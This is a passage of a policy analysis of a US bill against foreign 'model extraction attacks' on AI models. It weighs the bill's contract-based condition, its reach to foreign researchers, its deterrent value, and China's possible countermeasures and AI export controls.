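The third condition in the definition would let private companies decide part of what the government punishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own terms and can change them at any time. If a developer banned all training on its model's answers, a foreign customer who broke the ban could become an "attacker" in US law, even if it had paid the full price and used its real name. The differences in wording described earlier would also matter. OpenAI's restriction on the use of outputs fits the third condition fairly well, while Anthropic's ban on building a competing product may not be specific enough.

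Supporters can reply that the bill calls authorized training a legitimate research method and excludes anything the provider permits. They can add that any rule against unauthorized access depends on what the owner has authorized. These replies work well for the first two conditions, which concern evasion and fraud. They are weaker for the third, because breaking a contract normally leads to a private claim for damages, not a place on a government blacklist.

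The bill could also affect foreign researchers. Its title and purpose refer to foreign adversaries, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they live. If the students who built Alpaca had worked in Toronto instead of at Stanford, a US agency might have had to decide whether they belonged on the list. The bill covers improving a model as well as replicating one, so a team in London that used Claude's answers to train a small safety filter could face the same question. Safety researchers often send thousands of similar queries about one dangerous subject, and officials may infer a distiller's purpose from patterns like this one.

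The bill applies only to foreigners, so Americans couldn't be listed for the same conduct. It would not cover xAI, for example, despite what Musk admitted in court. China's government already accuses Washington of a double standard, and the law itself would be an example. A supporter would say that American courts can already deal with American companies and that the bill is about national security.

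Officials probably wouldn't pursue a Canadian university, and sanctions would be optional even if they did. But they would have to put anyone the assessment identified on the public list. Congress could remove most of this risk by dropping the third condition and limiting the bill to companies in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or acting for them. It would lose very little, since nearly all the campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies describe involve false accounts or attempts to get around regional restrictions.

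The penalties may also do little to deter distillation. Zhipu and SenseTime were already on the Entity List, and a listed company has less to lose from being listed again. A distiller can also conceal its identity by using a reseller, which can in turn operate through a new shell company.

Supporters reply that the current risk of punishment is close to zero, so almost any penalty would be an improvement. Their strongest argument is that Chinese developers increasingly want to earn money abroad. The House report finds that they have begun charging for what they first gave away. A company with paying customers in Europe or Southeast Asia has more to lose from a public accusation and a ban on dealings with Americans than one that only publishes free weights. Hansen adds that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones more time to make their models safe, though that assumes the American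 companies would spend the time on safety rather than on competing with each other.

### China's countermeasures

China's government could make the penalties expensive for Americans by retaliating. It threatened countermeasures over the September advisory and again over the sanctions in Ding's case, without saying what they would be. It has strong options because China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons.

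In the fall of 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, and in November each government suspended its measures for a year. Their dispute covered much more than these two rules, but the United States did temporarily give up an extension of the list much like the one in H.R. 8283. A president might well choose not to use the Act's optional sanctions, to avoid a similar dispute.

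China is also preparing to restrict exports of its own AI. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

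Like American export law, the Chinese draft distinguishes between handing over a model and answering questions with it. The draft would not stop an American company from collecting Qwen's answers through an API, and the American rules don't stop Alibaba from collecting Claude's.

The two governments' rules could overlap for Chinese developers. A company that wants to run a restricted model in a large Malaysian data center might need Beijing's permission to send the model there, and the data center might need Washington's permission to supply the chips. The company could avoid both requirements by serving the same customers from China, but it may not have the chips to do so.
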